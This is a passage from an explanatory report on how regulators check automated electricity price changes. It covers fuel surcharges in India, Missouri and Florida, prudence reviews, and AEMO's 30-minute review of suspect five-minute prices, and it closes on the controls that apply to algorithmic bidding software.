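By the Central Electricity Authority's count, regulators allow automatic adjustment in 33 of 36 states and territories, all except Tamil Nadu, Uttar Pradesh and West Bengal. Only 18 use the formula in the national rule. Meghalaya's state utility bases its surcharge on the national rules, and MeECL's *FPPAS Calculation* (2026) repeats the wording in those rules that billing happens "without going through regulatory approval process".

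Later amendments have not changed the bands. The Ministry of Power's *Electricity (Amendment) Rules, 2023* (2023) corrected cross-references and clarified one term in the formula. News On AIR's *Govt amends Electricity Rules to strengthen captive power framework, boost industrial competitiveness* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendment dealt with power plants that companies run for their own use.

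The Central Electricity Authority has proposed a larger change, in which companies would collect a steady base surcharge every month, set from the average of past years, and pay actual cost increases out of that fund. Gujarat already does something similar, with a base charge of Rs 2.76 per unit in 2024–25. Under the proposal, the commission would approve a yearly amount before customers paid it, and the monthly calculation would mostly affect the fund. A mistake in that calculation would then be less likely to reach a bill before somebody found it.

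### Missouri shares the overrun

Missouri's fuel clause has no percentage trigger, and every change goes to the commission's staff. The utility bears 5% of any cost above the level in its base prices and keeps 5% of any saving.

In its filing of 1 December 2025, Ameren reported net energy costs of $268.5 million for June to September, $93.3 million more than the $175.2 million in base prices. Customers owe 95% of the difference, or $88.6 million, and Ameren absorbs the other $4.7 million. Adding $5.5 million in interest and subtracting a $2.2 million true-up from an earlier period gives $91.9 million. Ameren divides that by expected sales of 21.6 billion kWh to get 0.426 cents per kWh. It then adds the charge left over from the previous period and adjusts for power lost in the wires. As a result, a household using 1,000 kWh a month pays $5.40 under the clause, up from $3.30.

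This 64% rise in the fuel charge had a far shorter review than a general tariff case. According to the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Staff's Recommendation to Approve Tariff Sheet*, staff have 30 days to check a filing and the commissioners have 60 days to act. The commissioners have a veto, in the terms used earlier, because they can approve the new charge, let it take effect without an order, or reject it and open a proceeding if it doesn't follow the rules.

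The staff matched Ameren's costs and sales to its monthly reports, checked the interest and recommended approval after 28 days. Their recommendation calls the increase a "decrease" in one place and gives the wrong year for its start, but neither error affects the price. The staff would probably have caught an arithmetic error, but they did not examine whether the costs were necessary. Ameren attributed much of the overrun to power station outages, including a long refuelling stop at its Callaway nuclear plant. The prudence review considers whether the company could have avoided any of that cost, but it takes place long after customers have started paying.

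The 5% share is meant to give the company its own reason to check. RMI counts nine states with some form of sharing and says most other states where utilities own their power stations let them pass on fuel costs in full. Montana's main electric utility bears 10% of the difference, and Wyoming's Rocky Mountain Power bears 20%. In Wisconsin, utilities absorb any difference within 2% of the forecast, and customers pay or receive any amount beyond that.

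Sharing works without any reviewer, which is useful if a model produces more forecasts than people can check. But a 5% share is a weak incentive. If a bad forecast led Harrow Vale to waste $10 million on gas, the company would lose $500,000 and its customers $9.5 million. A larger share would make the company more careful, but it would also cost the company more when gas prices rose for reasons it couldn't control.

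### Florida's 10% test

Florida sets fuel charges once a year. At a November 2025 hearing, commissioners considered the 2026 charges together with true-ups for 2024 and 2025 (The Florida Channel, *11/4/25 Public Service Commission Fuel Cost Recovery Clause Hearing*, 2025). Between hearings, a utility or another party can petition for a mid-course correction (Florida Public Service Commission, *Initiation of rulemaking*, 2010).

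The rule that came out of that process, the Florida Public Service Commission's *Petition for Mid-Course Correction*, contains a 10% test. A utility divides the surplus or shortfall it expects at the end of the year by its fuel revenue for the year. If the result is 10% or more in either direction, the utility must promptly notify the commission and either ask for a new price or explain why a correction isn't practical.

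Harrow Vale collects $168 million a year from its 4.0-cent fuel charge. If its true cost were 4.4 cents all year, it would end the year $16.8 million short, exactly 10%, and would have to write to the commission. At 4.3 cents, the shortfall would be 7.5% and the company would not have to write. The price would not change in either case until the commission approved it.

A company must tell the regulator when its projected shortfall or surplus passes the 10% threshold. Smaller changes still need approval, and a company can request a correction before it reaches the threshold. Covering surpluses matters because a utility that is collecting too much has less reason to report it. But the calculation relies on the company's own forecast for the rest of the year, so a model that underestimates the surplus could keep it below the threshold.

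A regulator can reject a requested increase. Utility Dive reported an earlier case in which Duke Energy was under-recovering its fuel costs by about 13.6% and asked for another $4.70 a month per customer. The commission's staff supported the request, but the commissioners declined it. This only delayed the cost to customers until the following year, when the increase might coincide with another one.

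### Other exceptions to a full case

Regulators can also avoid or shorten the full procedure in several other ways. The utilities chapter of the Florida Statutes (*Rate adjustment orders*) has separate sections for interim rates, experimental and transitional rates, and limited proceedings. Some utilities have a formula rate plan, which adjusts rates for most of their costs the way a fuel clause does for fuel. Others have a multi-year plan, in which one order sets several increases in advance. Lowrey (2026), of S&P Global's Regulatory Research Associates, counted at least 16 requests for multi-year plans among the US rate cases filed in 2025.

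| Route | What the regulator approves | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment clause | A formula for one type of cost | The price follows the cost, with a later true-up |
| Formula rate plan | A formula for most costs, including the return | The price changes yearly without a full case |
| Multi-year plan | Several increases in one order | Later increases start on schedule |
| Small change | A band, such as India's 5% | The utility bills changes inside the band at once |
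| Limited proceeding | One cost or project | Other costs wait for the next full case |
| Interim rate | A temporary price during a case | The utility refunds any excess after the final order |
| Emergency rate | A quick increase on limited evidence | A fuller review follows |

Regulators can still vote on a price change in an emergency. In January 2001, when California's utilities were close to running out of money, the state's commission approved a 90-day surcharge of one cent per kWh. Customers paid it immediately, but the commission kept the power to refund them. When an AI-proposed price cannot wait, a refund condition protects customers better than a hurried approval, provided that someone reviews the price later.

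### How much of a request regulators grant

American regulators approved 58% of the money that utilities requested in 2023 and 2024, according to PowerLines. They rarely reject a request outright. Utilities filed 83 requests in 2025. By the start of 2026, nearly half were still pending and regulators had rejected two, or about one in twenty of those decided. Florida Power & Light, which made the largest request of the year, settled for $1.65 billion, two thirds of what it had requested.

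A count of rejections can make review look weaker than it is. Regulators usually cut a request instead of refusing it, and a company can withdraw its request before the regulator decides. Lowrey notes that many utilities withdrew or postponed cases early in the COVID-19 pandemic to spare struggling customers, and a list of rejections would omit these cases. Utilities also know what their regulator disallowed last time and leave it out of the next filing. If Harrow Vale's managers correct the double count because they expect the analyst to ask for the list of contracts, the review has worked even though the analyst approves everything she sees.

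Settlements have a similar effect. An intervenor can bargain for a lower increase only if the company fears a worse ruling from the commissioners without a deal. The parties have already made the cuts by the time the agreement reaches the commissioners, so approving it unchanged may be sensible.

The 58% figure can also mislead in the other direction, by making review look stricter than it is. A company that needs $60 million and expects a cut can ask for $100 million. If the regulator removes $40 million, customers pay what they would have paid had the company asked only for what it needed. If the company needed only $50 million, customers overpay by $10 million despite the 40% cut. The share of money granted therefore doesn't measure how much of an excessive request regulators catch, because measuring that would require knowing the correct price.

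Lowrey's counts generally leave out formula rate plans and most cases in which the company asks for less than $5 million. The price changes that get the lightest review are therefore the least likely to appear in statistics about review.

### Whether allowed returns are too high

The return on equity, the profit a regulator allows on shareholders' money, is one part of the price that researchers can compare with an outside benchmark. American courts say the return should attract enough capital and roughly match what investors could earn on a comparable investment elsewhere. If shareholders have put $1 billion into Harrow Vale, half a percentage point of return is worth $5 million a year, or $10 per household if households pay all of it.

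Regulators trim this number. S&P Global (2025) found that utilities filing cases in June 2025 sought returns of 9.90% to 10.85%, while regulators deciding other cases that month allowed 9.50% to 9.80%. The gap is only a rough measure of the cut because these are different cases.

Two academic studies suggest that even the lower figures are generous. Rode and Fischbeck's *Regulated equity returns* (2019) examined nearly four decades of American electricity cases and found that allowed returns exceeded the interest on safe government debt by a large and growing margin. Standard financial models of risk did not explain the growth. Werner and Jarvis's *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (2022) likewise found that allowed returns had fallen far less than the cost of capital, so customers paid more and utilities had a reason to own more equipment.

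The main difficulty is the benchmark, because nobody can observe the return that investors require, and estimates of it depend on the model and the starting date. A utility can also argue that wildfires and tighter regulation have made its shares riskier than the old data suggest. But the studies examine the resulting price, which approval rates don't show, and they suggest how a regulator could trim nearly every request and still allow too much. If companies request high returns and regulators settle slightly lower, or copy what other states have allowed, allowed returns across the country can stay too high for years.

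### What prudence reviews have disallowed

Missouri law requires a prudence review of each fuel clause at least every 18 months. According to the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Eleventh Prudence Review of Costs Related to the Fuel Adjustment Clause* (2025), staff must judge, without hindsight, whether a reasonable person would have found both the company's information and its decision process reasonable at the time. They recommend a refund only if a decision was imprudent and harmed customers.

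Ameren failed its first two reviews because it had sold power to two other utilities and kept the revenue from those contracts out of the fuel clause, so customers did not get the benefit. According to testimony from Eaves, a witness in the second case, the Missouri Public Service Commission ordered a refund of $17,169,838 plus interest after the first review. In the second review, staff recommended returning about $26.3 million more, according to the commission. KBIA's *PSC* (2013) reports that the commissioners ordered that refund, which Ameren paid by lowering a later fuel charge.

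These reviews led to substantial refunds of charges that the quicker check of each fuel charge had let through. They were also slow. The second refund covered sales that began in October 2009, but the order came only at the end of July 2013. Two refunds from one company are weak evidence of how often reviewers elsewhere find imprudence.

The Missouri Public Service Commission staff's eleventh prudence review covered June 2023 to September 2024 and found no imprudence. The commission's *Order Accepting Staff’s Report on Eleventh Prudence Review* (2025) came 11 days after the staff's report. Nobody had asked for a hearing, and a law judge signed the order under delegated authority.

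When the staff reported, the case had been open for almost six months, and they had questioned the company and reconciled its general ledger with two other sets of records. Their work was the check that mattered, and the signature only closed the case, so someone who read only the order could mistake the approval for a rubber stamp. It is harder to say whether the staff missed anything, because a second team would have to repeat the review to find out.

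The ban on hindsight would make AI-based decisions hard to judge. Suppose Harrow Vale overbought gas because its model had counted a contract twice. The faulty forecast alone wouldn't make the purchase imprudent. Staff would have to ask what the managers knew about the model, whether they had tested it and whether anyone had compared its inputs with the contracts. If the company had kept no record of the inputs, both it and staff would struggle to show whether its process was reasonable.

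### AI on both sides of the case

PPL's question-answering agents and the drafting tools that consultants advertise are for utilities, but regulators are getting AI tools too. In *Beyond Algorithms*, a working draft from the University of Florida, Castaneda and Jamison (2025) describe ChatPURC, an assistant for utility regulators that their research centre helped to build. It runs on ChatGPT and adds references from a collection of nearly 2,000 research papers. Castaneda and Jamison expect such tools to help small agencies most, because those agencies have the fewest staff.

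It is unclear whether AI will leave reviewers with more work or less. Much of what Missouri's staff did in their 28 days was match a fuel filing to a ledger. Software can do that quickly, which could free staff to ask about the nuclear outage. But a company that can produce an answer in minutes can also produce a much longer one, and intervenors with AI can send many more questions. The regulator's analyst would then have more to read before the same deadline.

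The number of cases has not yet surged. Lowrey counted about 151 decisions and 135 new American electricity and gas cases in 2025, down from 156 new cases in each of the previous two years. The money at stake rose by 35% to $22.06 billion, which Lowrey attributes to investment, inflation and multi-year plans. These figures do not measure whether filings became longer or needed extra rounds of questions, and no one seems to have published measurements of reviewers' hours before and after AI came into use.

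AI review can also create work. Castaneda and Jamison describe how the US government used AI to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool relied on outdated versions, sometimes read only the first 10,000 characters (about four pages) and invented financial values. It flagged thousands of contracts for cancellation, and legal challenges followed. With the same limit, a tool reviewing Harrow Vale's filing would read the summary but miss the list where the gas contract appears twice.

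Access to documents may matter as much as the quality of the software. Evergy asked Kansas regulators to keep its confidential data out of AI tools. The request has an obvious justification, since a leak could expose what the company pays for fuel. But fuel contracts are among the documents that companies most often keep confidential. If a company is allowed to use AI on its own contracts while consumer groups have to read them by hand, the company has faster tools as well as more knowledge of the costs.

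## Human review of five-minute prices in Australia

Control-room staff in Australia's National Electricity Market, which covers the eastern and southern states, have 30 minutes to check a suspect wholesale price, compared with the 30 days that staff at Missouri's regulator have to check a fuel charge. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the market, and its web page *Effectiveness of MII Procedures* lists a report on these checks for every year from 2011 to 2025. The 2020 and 2021 reports are especially useful because they cover whether the reviewers turned out to be right, which an approval rate doesn't measure.

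The program that calculates the prices is an optimiser, not a learning system. It uses companies' bids, a demand forecast, readings from the network, and limits that engineers have written as equations. If the software works properly, a wrong price is therefore usually the result of wrong data. Reviewing an AI's price would probably be harder, because a learning system can also produce a bad price from good data.

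### How a price gets flagged

A separate automatic check compares every interval with the previous one in each of the market's five regions. It flags the interval for human review if a region's price and the power flow on a link to that region have both changed by more than a set amount. AEMO's *Automated procedures for identifying intervals subject to review* (2023) gives the formulas that took effect on 13 December 2023.

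The price test uses two numbers, X and Y. X is $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in every region, in Australian dollars like all prices in this market. Y is 4 in Tasmania and 3 elsewhere. The check takes the smaller of the two prices, ignoring any minus sign, and applies one of two conditions:

- if the smaller price is above X, the change divided by the smaller price must exceed Y
- if the smaller price is X or less, the change must exceed X × Y

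These amount to a single rule:

change in price > Y × (the larger of X and the smaller price)

Without X, a move from $1 to $5 would count as a large jump although it hardly matters to anyone. With X at 20 and Y at 3, the rule works like this:

| Previous price | New price | Change | Change must exceed | Meets the price test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $220 | $170 | $150 | Yes (170 ÷ 50 = 3.4) |
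| $50 | $190 | $140 | $150 | No |
| $10 | $65 | $55 | $60 | No |
| −$72 | $0 | $72 | $60 | Yes |

The test treats sudden price falls the same as sudden rises. It uses the program's raw prices, which can be far above the legal maximum because the program applies huge penalties for breaking a network limit. Tasmania's raw price reached $1,858,357.91 in one interval in January 2021. AEMO cuts such prices to the legal maximum before publishing them.

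The flow test uses a third number, Z. The planned flow on a link must change by more than Z megawatts (MW) from one interval to the next:

| Link | Regions | Z (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| QNI | Queensland and New South Wales | 240 or 450, depending on direction |
| Terranora | Queensland and New South Wales | 100 |
| Victoria–New South Wales | Victoria and New South Wales | 500 |
| Heywood | Victoria and South Australia | 300 |
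| Murraylink | Victoria and South Australia | 100 |
| Basslink | Tasmania and Victoria | 190 |

If the flows stay steady, a price that jumps from $50 to $220 therefore becomes final without anyone at AEMO having to look at it. Requiring both changes reduces the number of flags, but it misses any error that changes the price without changing the flows. For a region that is electrically cut off from the others, with no flow in either interval, the price test alone is enough to trigger a review.

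The last test concerns reserves. The program also buys services from power stations, batteries and large users that stand ready to steady the grid's frequency, for example when a power station fails. It calculates how much of each service a region needs. Under the 2023 procedure, an interval went to review if the requirement for any of ten services exceeded 500 MW, regardless of prices and flows. Unlike the other tests, this one is based on the level of the requirement rather than a change, so it keeps flagging intervals for as long as the requirement stays high.

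### Thirty minutes to accept or replace

When an interval meets the tests, AEMO's system sends the market a notice that the interval's prices are not yet firm. Staff then have 30 minutes to check for a manifestly incorrect input, meaning plainly wrong data fed to the pricing program. If they find one, AEMO replaces the prices with those from the most recent interval that was not under review. If they don't decide in time, the original prices become final. The intervals that follow also go under review until staff decide on the first one or its time runs out.

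Reviewers can therefore reject a price, but if they don't act in time, the automated price stands. This default is less reckless than it would be at Harrow Vale, because customers have already used the power and the review affects only who pays whom.

The staff can't reject a price because it is high or because a company's bidding software made a foolish bid, since the bid is still what the company chose to submit. Separate rules, including an administered price cap, limit prices that stay very high. The staff also can't enter the correct price. AEMO must instead use the price from a few minutes earlier in every region, including those that the bad data may not have affected.

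Under the market rules, each replaced price also counts as a scheduling error by AEMO, and companies that lost money can apply for compensation. A reviewer who rejects a price is therefore recording a mistake by their own employer. There is no evidence that this discourages reviewers from rejecting prices, but an outside reviewer would not have this conflict of interest.

Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a person made the decision. AEMO's system sends out a notice when prices become firm, whether staff accepted them or the time ran out. In a notice issued at 17:35 on 24 April 2024, AEMO (2024) said it had reviewed the interval ending at 17:10 and found no incorrect inputs. That interval began at 17:05, so the notice went out as the 30 minutes expired. Someone may have finished checking at the last minute, or the price may have timed out. The annual reports for 2020 and 2021 mark each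 price as accepted or rejected but don't separate decisions from timeouts.

### What the designers expected

In 2001 the body that then administered the market's rules decided that correcting prices was premature and that the operator should first improve its data. By early 2005 wrong data was producing a wrong price only once every two or three months, according to Brian Spalding's *Proposed Code Change to Introduce Revision of Dispatch Pricing* (2005). Spalding was chief operating officer of NEMMCO, which ran the market before AEMO.

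In 2004, four of the remaining errors sent prices as high as $9,600 and as low as −$1,000, each time for a single interval. They had little effect on average prices over the whole year, raising South Australia's by 14 cents, to $41.61, and Victoria's by 7 cents.

Spalding argued for human review on the grounds that it was very hard for software to tell an incorrect result from an unusual but correct one, whereas control-room staff could normally do so "reliably and quickly". The proposal bases this claim on experience and gives no success rate. It says NEMMCO would have detected within 30 minutes the bad inputs behind the four errors of 2004, but the people who made that judgement already knew the data was wrong.

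The 30-minute limit came from a similar judgement. NEMMCO reasoned that if staff couldn't find a significant error in half an hour, they would need a detailed analysis lasting until at least the end of the next working day. Until then, traders would not know which prices counted.

NEMMCO also proposed requiring that at least half of the intervals the trigger flagged involve a real error or the sudden return to normal just after one. It expected fewer than eight false positives a year, based on the 2004 data.

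### Why the regulator dropped the standard

The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which makes the market's rules, adopted the scheme, and it started on 1 June 2006. According to AEMC's *Removal of Performance Standard for Identifying Manifestly Incorrect Inputs* (2009), a preliminary review in August 2006 found that only 8.26% of flagged events involved an incorrect input, against a target of 50%.

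NEMMCO adjusted the triggers, and in May 2007 it tested higher and lower settings on past data. No setting reached 50%. Ordinary events, such as a company changing its bids or a lightning risk on a link, moved prices and flows just as sharply as bad data did and happened far more often. Much higher thresholds would have cut false positives but risked missing real errors.

NEMMCO also pointed out that better data lowered its precision, the share of flagged prices that were wrong. Suppose the trigger flags 10 wrong prices and 110 correct ones in a year, for a precision of 8.3%. If new meters prevent five of the errors, the trigger flags 5 wrong prices and the same 110 correct ones. Precision falls to 4.3%, further from the operator's target, even though customers are better off.

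The AEMC removed the standard in February 2009 because it considered it unachievable. Nobody objected. An industry group supported the change on condition that the operator kept reviewing the trigger and reporting on it, and the AEMC left those duties in place.

Dropping the 50% target made sense, because precision depends so much on how rare errors are. But the AEMC didn't replace it with a target for the catch rate, which is closer to what customers need. It also removed a separate duty to review the trigger if a report showed that the trigger had missed the standard. After that, the operator had to publish how the trigger performed but didn't have to act on the results, however poor they were.

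### The record for 2020 and 2021

In 2020 the trigger flagged 376 intervals, and none contained an incorrect input. AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Dispatch Intervals Subject to Review* (2021) traces 80% of these false positives to two links.

Terranora accounted for 126 of them, mostly because the program can lower the total cost by wasting power when the price is negative. It does this by sending electricity along routes that lose more of it in the wires. Flows on Terranora then swing back and forth by just over 80 MW, which was enough to exceed the threshold at the time. Heywood accounted for another 172, of which 150 came from companies changing their bids. Wind and solar farms would switch the output they offered between negative and positive prices, and the regional price would jump by hundreds of dollars.

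Those prices were correct by the review's standard, because the program had processed the bids properly. Software now makes most rebids by renewable and battery plants, so it may have made many of these bids, but AEMO's tables don't record whether a person or software made each one. If automated bidding makes prices jump more often, the people who look for data errors also have more false positives to clear.

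In 2021 the trigger flagged 616 intervals, according to AEMO's *Effectiveness of Automated Procedures for Identifying Trading Intervals Subject to Review* (2022). The report's appendix has 845 numbered rows because it lists each affected region and link separately, so one interval can fill several rows. For example, the interval ending at 16:45 on 24 January fills four.

The trigger flagged 616 cases, of which five contained an incorrect input. Staff caught two of the five, both on 17 June, and wrongly accepted the other three. The trigger's precision was 0.8%, a tenth of the 2006 figure. It produced 611 false positives, but its designers had expected fewer than eight.

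Two of the missed errors came on 24 January, after AEMO lost some of the readings that its system collects from the network. Queensland's price rose from $427 to $2,173 in the interval ending at 16:35, rose to $15,000 in the next, and fell to $150 in the one after that. AEMO lists the first and third of these intervals as flagged and wrongly accepted. The second isn't on the list, although its price had risen almost sevenfold. The appendix suggests this is because the planned flow on the main link to New South Wales had changed by only 23 MW. Staff could still have reviewed that interval, because it came straight after a flagged one.

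The third miss was in Tasmania on 27 January, when someone accidentally disabled a protection scheme on the Basslink cable and the price rose from $34 to $1,279. In November 2022, almost 22 months later, AEMO wrote that it "will declare" a scheduling error for this incident. Companies that had lost money could not seek compensation without that declaration.

The reviewers rejected two of the five wrong prices, or 40%. This is a better measure of their performance than their overall approval rate of 99.7% (614 of 616 prices), which was high because 611 of the prices were correct.

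Five cases are too few to establish a catch rate. Even if they had been independent, catching two of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. They were not independent, because they came from three incidents, of which staff caught one. AEMO also reviewed its own decisions, so an error that its staff missed both on the day and in the annual review would count as a correct acceptance. The figures also exclude errors that the trigger never flagged.

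### The error that staff caught

AEMO's *Report on Manifestly Incorrect Input that affected dispatch* (2021) describes the successful review of 17 June 2021. At 11:00 AEMO allowed the network company AusNet Services to replace metering equipment at Dederang, a substation in Victoria. At about 12:10 alarms warned of suspect readings from the transformers there. Staff entered corrected values for some of the readings, but other suspect readings kept reaching the pricing program, which calculated that a transformer was close to overloading.

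Victoria's price rose from $204 to $15,000 in the interval ending at 12:20. For every 1,000 MW of demand, five minutes at that price adds about $1.2 million to what buyers owe. Staff overrode the remaining bad readings at 12:29 and began replacing prices at 12:34, about six minutes before the deadline for the first interval. They replaced the prices for four intervals, then accepted those for the next six after finding nothing wrong.

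The annual review counts two intervals as caught by staff that day, rather than four. It seems to include only the two that met the tests themselves, and to leave out the two that came under review because they followed a flagged interval. Because the sample is so small, counting all four would raise the catch rate from two out of five to four out of seven.

The replacement prices were rough because each of the five regions got its price from the interval ending at 12:10. Victoria's price was $185, which was plausible. Queensland's was −$72 in all four intervals, although the program had calculated $19 for the last one.

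Staff also had unusual help in finding the error. AEMO had approved AusNet's work on the meters, and alarms had flagged the suspect readings before the price jumped. An error that set off no alarm would have been harder to find in the same half hour.

The trigger only just worked, because both flow changes barely exceeded their thresholds. The first flag came from Queensland, where the price had moved by $72 and the flow on the Terranora interconnector by 80.5 MW, against a threshold of 80 MW. AEMO couldn't say whether the bad readings were related to that flag. The second came from Victoria and South Australia, where the flow on the Heywood interconnector had changed by 153 MW, against a threshold of 150 MW.

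### Looser thresholds and a missed fault

After the false positives of 2020, AEMO proposed raising the Terranora threshold from 80 to 100 MW and the Heywood threshold from 150 to 300 MW. A 2015 upgrade had increased Heywood's capacity from 550 to 850 MW, and nobody had adjusted the threshold since. AEMO argued that fewer false positives would reduce uncertainty about prices and make staff less likely to reject a correct price. It received one submission, from Shell Energy, and the new thresholds took effect in July 2022.

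AEMO thought the change unlikely to increase the risk of missing an error, but its own figures for 17 June 2021 suggest otherwise. With thresholds of 100 and 300 MW, neither the 80.5 MW change on Terranora nor the 153 MW change on Heywood would have counted, and no other link moved far enough in any of the four intervals. The price and flow tests would have flagged none of those intervals, so the only error that staff caught in those two years would have gone through. One incident doesn't prove that the new thresholds are wrong, since they may spare staff hundreds of pointless reviews, but it would have been an obvious case to test them on.

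A much more expensive error, unrelated to those two links, followed within weeks. At 11:30 on 10 August 2022, AEMO installed an update meant only to make the pricing program run faster. AEMO's *Scheduling Error Report* (2022) explains that the update made the program use default values instead of some of its calculations. The reserve requirement from one formula, for example, jumped to more than 4,500 MW. The program bought almost five times the usual amount of some reserves, and their prices rose to or near the $15,500 maximum in every region. The fault lasted 13 intervals, and AEMO put the cost of the extra reserves and energy at about $200 million.

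The trigger flagged none of the 13 intervals because at that time it didn't take reserves into account. Staff could see that something was badly wrong, but the rules didn't let them start this kind of review themselves. They may add an interval to a review only if the trigger has flagged the one before it. The 2005 design relied on people because they could recognise what software could not, but they could use that judgement only after the software had flagged an interval.

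AEMO corrected the prices for six of the intervals under a separate procedure, which lets it recalculate prices when the program has had to break one of its limits. It revised the other seven the next day, although the rules did not provide for that. Staff reran the program with the fault removed, so the market got newly calculated prices instead of old ones, but the full set was not available until the end of the next day.

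Even if the trigger had worked, staff might have been too late to correct prices in the first few intervals. They needed about 40 minutes to trace the problem to the update, and by then the time allowed for reviewing the first prices would have run out. But they might have been able to act without knowing the cause if the size of the reserve requirement had convinced them that an input was wrong.

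An independent company had certified the new software before AEMO installed it, but none of the test cases included the type of formula that failed. AEMO had also classed the update as having no effect on results, so it didn't widely notify its operational staff beforehand. A short message to the control room might have saved much of those 40 minutes.

### A forecast of zero

An error on 19 August 2025 is a closer example of the risks of AI forecasting. Wind and solar farms can send AEMO forecasts of their own output, and many buy these from specialist companies. McArdle (2025) reports in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* that a software update at one such company set the forecasts for 34 plants to zero from 11:45 to 12:15. The plants kept generating, which left the grid with a surplus of about 1,550 MW and pushed its frequency above the normal range.

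It isn't public whether that company's forecasts came from a learning system. The pricing program would have treated the zeros the same way regardless, because it cannot check whether 34 plants could all have stopped at once. A person could have questioned the zeros, but only if they could see the forecasts. AEMO declared a scheduling error on 27 November, 100 days after the event.

### Thousands of notices in 2026

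An error in Tasmania in April 2022 had led AEMO to start looking at a test for reserves before the August 2022 fault. AEMO settled the design in July 2023, according to its *Consultation on the amendment of automated procedures* (2023). The 500 MW test took effect that December.

The test was based on the assumption that a requirement above 500 MW probably meant an error. A region's requirement depends on the largest single failure the grid must be able to survive. That is often the loss of a big generating unit, but when power lines are out of service, it can be the loss of a whole link to another region. In March and April 2026, several lines in northern New South Wales were out of service while the links carried more than 800 MW. The requirement correctly stayed above 500 MW for long periods, and the trigger flagged one interval after another.

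AEMO's *Amendment of FCAS Thresholds in the Automated Procedures* (2026) reports that the system sent out 6,650 automated notices between the start of the year and 7 April. If each interval produced two notices, one to open the review and one to close it, they covered about 3,300 intervals, or roughly one in every eight over that period. Nobody could have checked that many prices carefully, and companies that wanted to know which ones were really in doubt had to search through thousands of false alarms.

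AEMO proposed doubling the threshold to 1,000 MW for every service and region. It moved quickly because more line outages were coming. Consultation opened on 10 April and closed a week later with no submissions, and the change took effect on 28 April. The new threshold would still have flagged the fault of August 2022, when the requirement rose above 4,500 MW, but it would miss a smaller error, such as one that raised a requirement from 400 to 900 MW.

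A wider review of the trigger began in June. AEMO (2026) proposed new values for X in all regions, for the reserve test and for flows on the Victoria–New South Wales link and QNI. It also proposed a threshold for a new link between New South Wales and South Australia, and temporary thresholds for abnormal conditions. On 8 July, AEMO extended the consultation and published two reports, one on the trigger's performance in 2025 and one covering 2016 to 2025. The final report and revised procedures were due on 9 September 2026, so the current procedure may contain newer numbers for the formulas.

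X matters most when prices are low, as they often are on sunny days. With X at 20, a move from $10 to $80 meets the price test because the $70 change exceeds $60. If X were 50, the change would have to exceed $150. Temporary thresholds could handle the March 2026 problem more neatly than a permanent increase, because AEMO could raise a limit for the weeks when a line is out and then lower it again, though someone would have to remember to lower it.

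AEMO's reports are meant to help correct mistakes, but they are slow to appear. AEMO published its review of 2020 in October 2021 and changed the thresholds in July 2022, a year and a half after the last interval it had studied. It published its review of 2024 in December 2025.

### Western Australia

Western Australia has its own grid and wholesale market, which AEMO also runs. Staff there identify the intervals affected by bad data without a price-and-flow trigger to select them first. The aim is again to correct for manifestly incorrect inputs, and AEMO's *Annual Affected Dispatch Interval Report* (2024) describes the principle as falling back on an earlier "good" forecast.

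For each case AEMO must explain why it found the interval affected, whether that decision was correct and how it will prevent a repeat, according to AEMO's *Affected Dispatch Interval Report* (2025). Three incidents from 2025 show what staff find this way:

- On 21 January someone had given a set of network limits the wrong pricing label. AEMO reran the affected intervals with the label corrected, as AEMO's *Affected Dispatch Interval Report* (2025) for that month records.
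- On 5 February the readings from several plants dropped out and spoiled a forecast. AEMO (2025) replaced three intervals with the last good forecast, from 10:05, and corrected the inputs for later ones.
- In April the readings from a large battery at Kwinana froze at one value, which led to wrong demand forecasts and materially changed prices. AEMO (2025) had no record of what the forecasts should have been.

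Being able to rerun an interval with corrected inputs is an advantage over the eastern market's review, where staff can only copy an old price. But a rerun needs the right data, and the April case shows that sometimes nobody has it.

Staff in Western Australia can also act on an error that changes prices only moderately. For example, a frozen battery reading might raise a price from $50 to $90 for an hour. In the eastern market, that increase would not set off the trigger, so the rules would not let staff replace the price even if they noticed the frozen reading.

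The drawback is that staff have to notice the problem themselves. The eastern trigger compares every interval with the one before, including overnight, while staff may miss errors they aren't looking for. Relying on staff also makes the review harder to evaluate. Without a list of flagged prices, nobody can calculate its precision, and reports on the errors that staff found can't show how many they missed. The two approaches could work together, with a trigger that flags sudden jumps and staff who can open a review when they see bad data.

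## Limits on bids submitted by trading software

Neither the EU nor Australia requires a person to approve each electricity bid that software submits. Both hold the trading company responsible for its bids and expect it to supervise the software, mainly by setting limits beforehand and watching for faults. These limits can stop an absurd bid, but they are much less effective against software that raises prices through a long series of ordinary bids.

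### How one bid changes the price

Suppose a small market needs 880 MW for the next five minutes and receives four offers:

| Seller | Quantity | Price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Wind farms | 500 MW | $0 |
| Coal plant | 300 MW | $40 |
| Battery | 100 MW | $90 |
| Gas plant | 300 MW | $120 |

The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first. Wind and coal cover 800 MW, the battery supplies the last 80 MW, and every seller receives $90. If the battery's software forecasts a price of $400 at six o'clock and raises its offer to $150 to save its charge, the battery sells nothing and the gas plant supplies the last 80 MW instead. Every seller then receives $120, and buyers pay $2,200 more for those five minutes.

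Software for a wind farm forecasts the weather and sets how much electricity to offer at each price. A supplier's software forecasts how much its customers will use and buys that amount. In Europe, much of this trade happens in an auction the day before delivery, and companies then adjust their positions in the intraday market as their forecasts change.

In Australia, a bid divides a plant's output among ten price bands. The company fixes the prices the day before and can then only move quantities between bands. pdView's software manual, *Automated Bid Submission Processes*, describes a process in which a person submits the first bid and the algorithm revises it, keeping its price bands and the plant's physical details. In the example, a person would have chosen $90 and $150 as possible prices, and the software would have picked between them hours later. Users can also stop the algorithm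 from rebidding in the last minutes before delivery, when rivals have the least time to respond.

### Limits, alarms and a way to stop

Nord Pool, an exchange that runs power auctions in northern Europe, wrote *REMIT Best Practice* (2026), a guide to these controls, with 19 energy companies and a traders' association, so it reflects what the industry considers workable. The guide recommends that a company first test a new algorithm away from the live market. Tests include running it against an algorithm with the opposite strategy and checking whether a rival could trick it into moving the price drastically.

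A committee or a single manager then approves the algorithm for release, after seeing a plain-language description, a risk assessment and the test results. No one has to approve the algorithm's individual bids. The approver can set each limit as a range, so that traders can later adjust the algorithm within it without asking again. During its first 100 hours, the algorithm might trade only a tenth of its intended volume.

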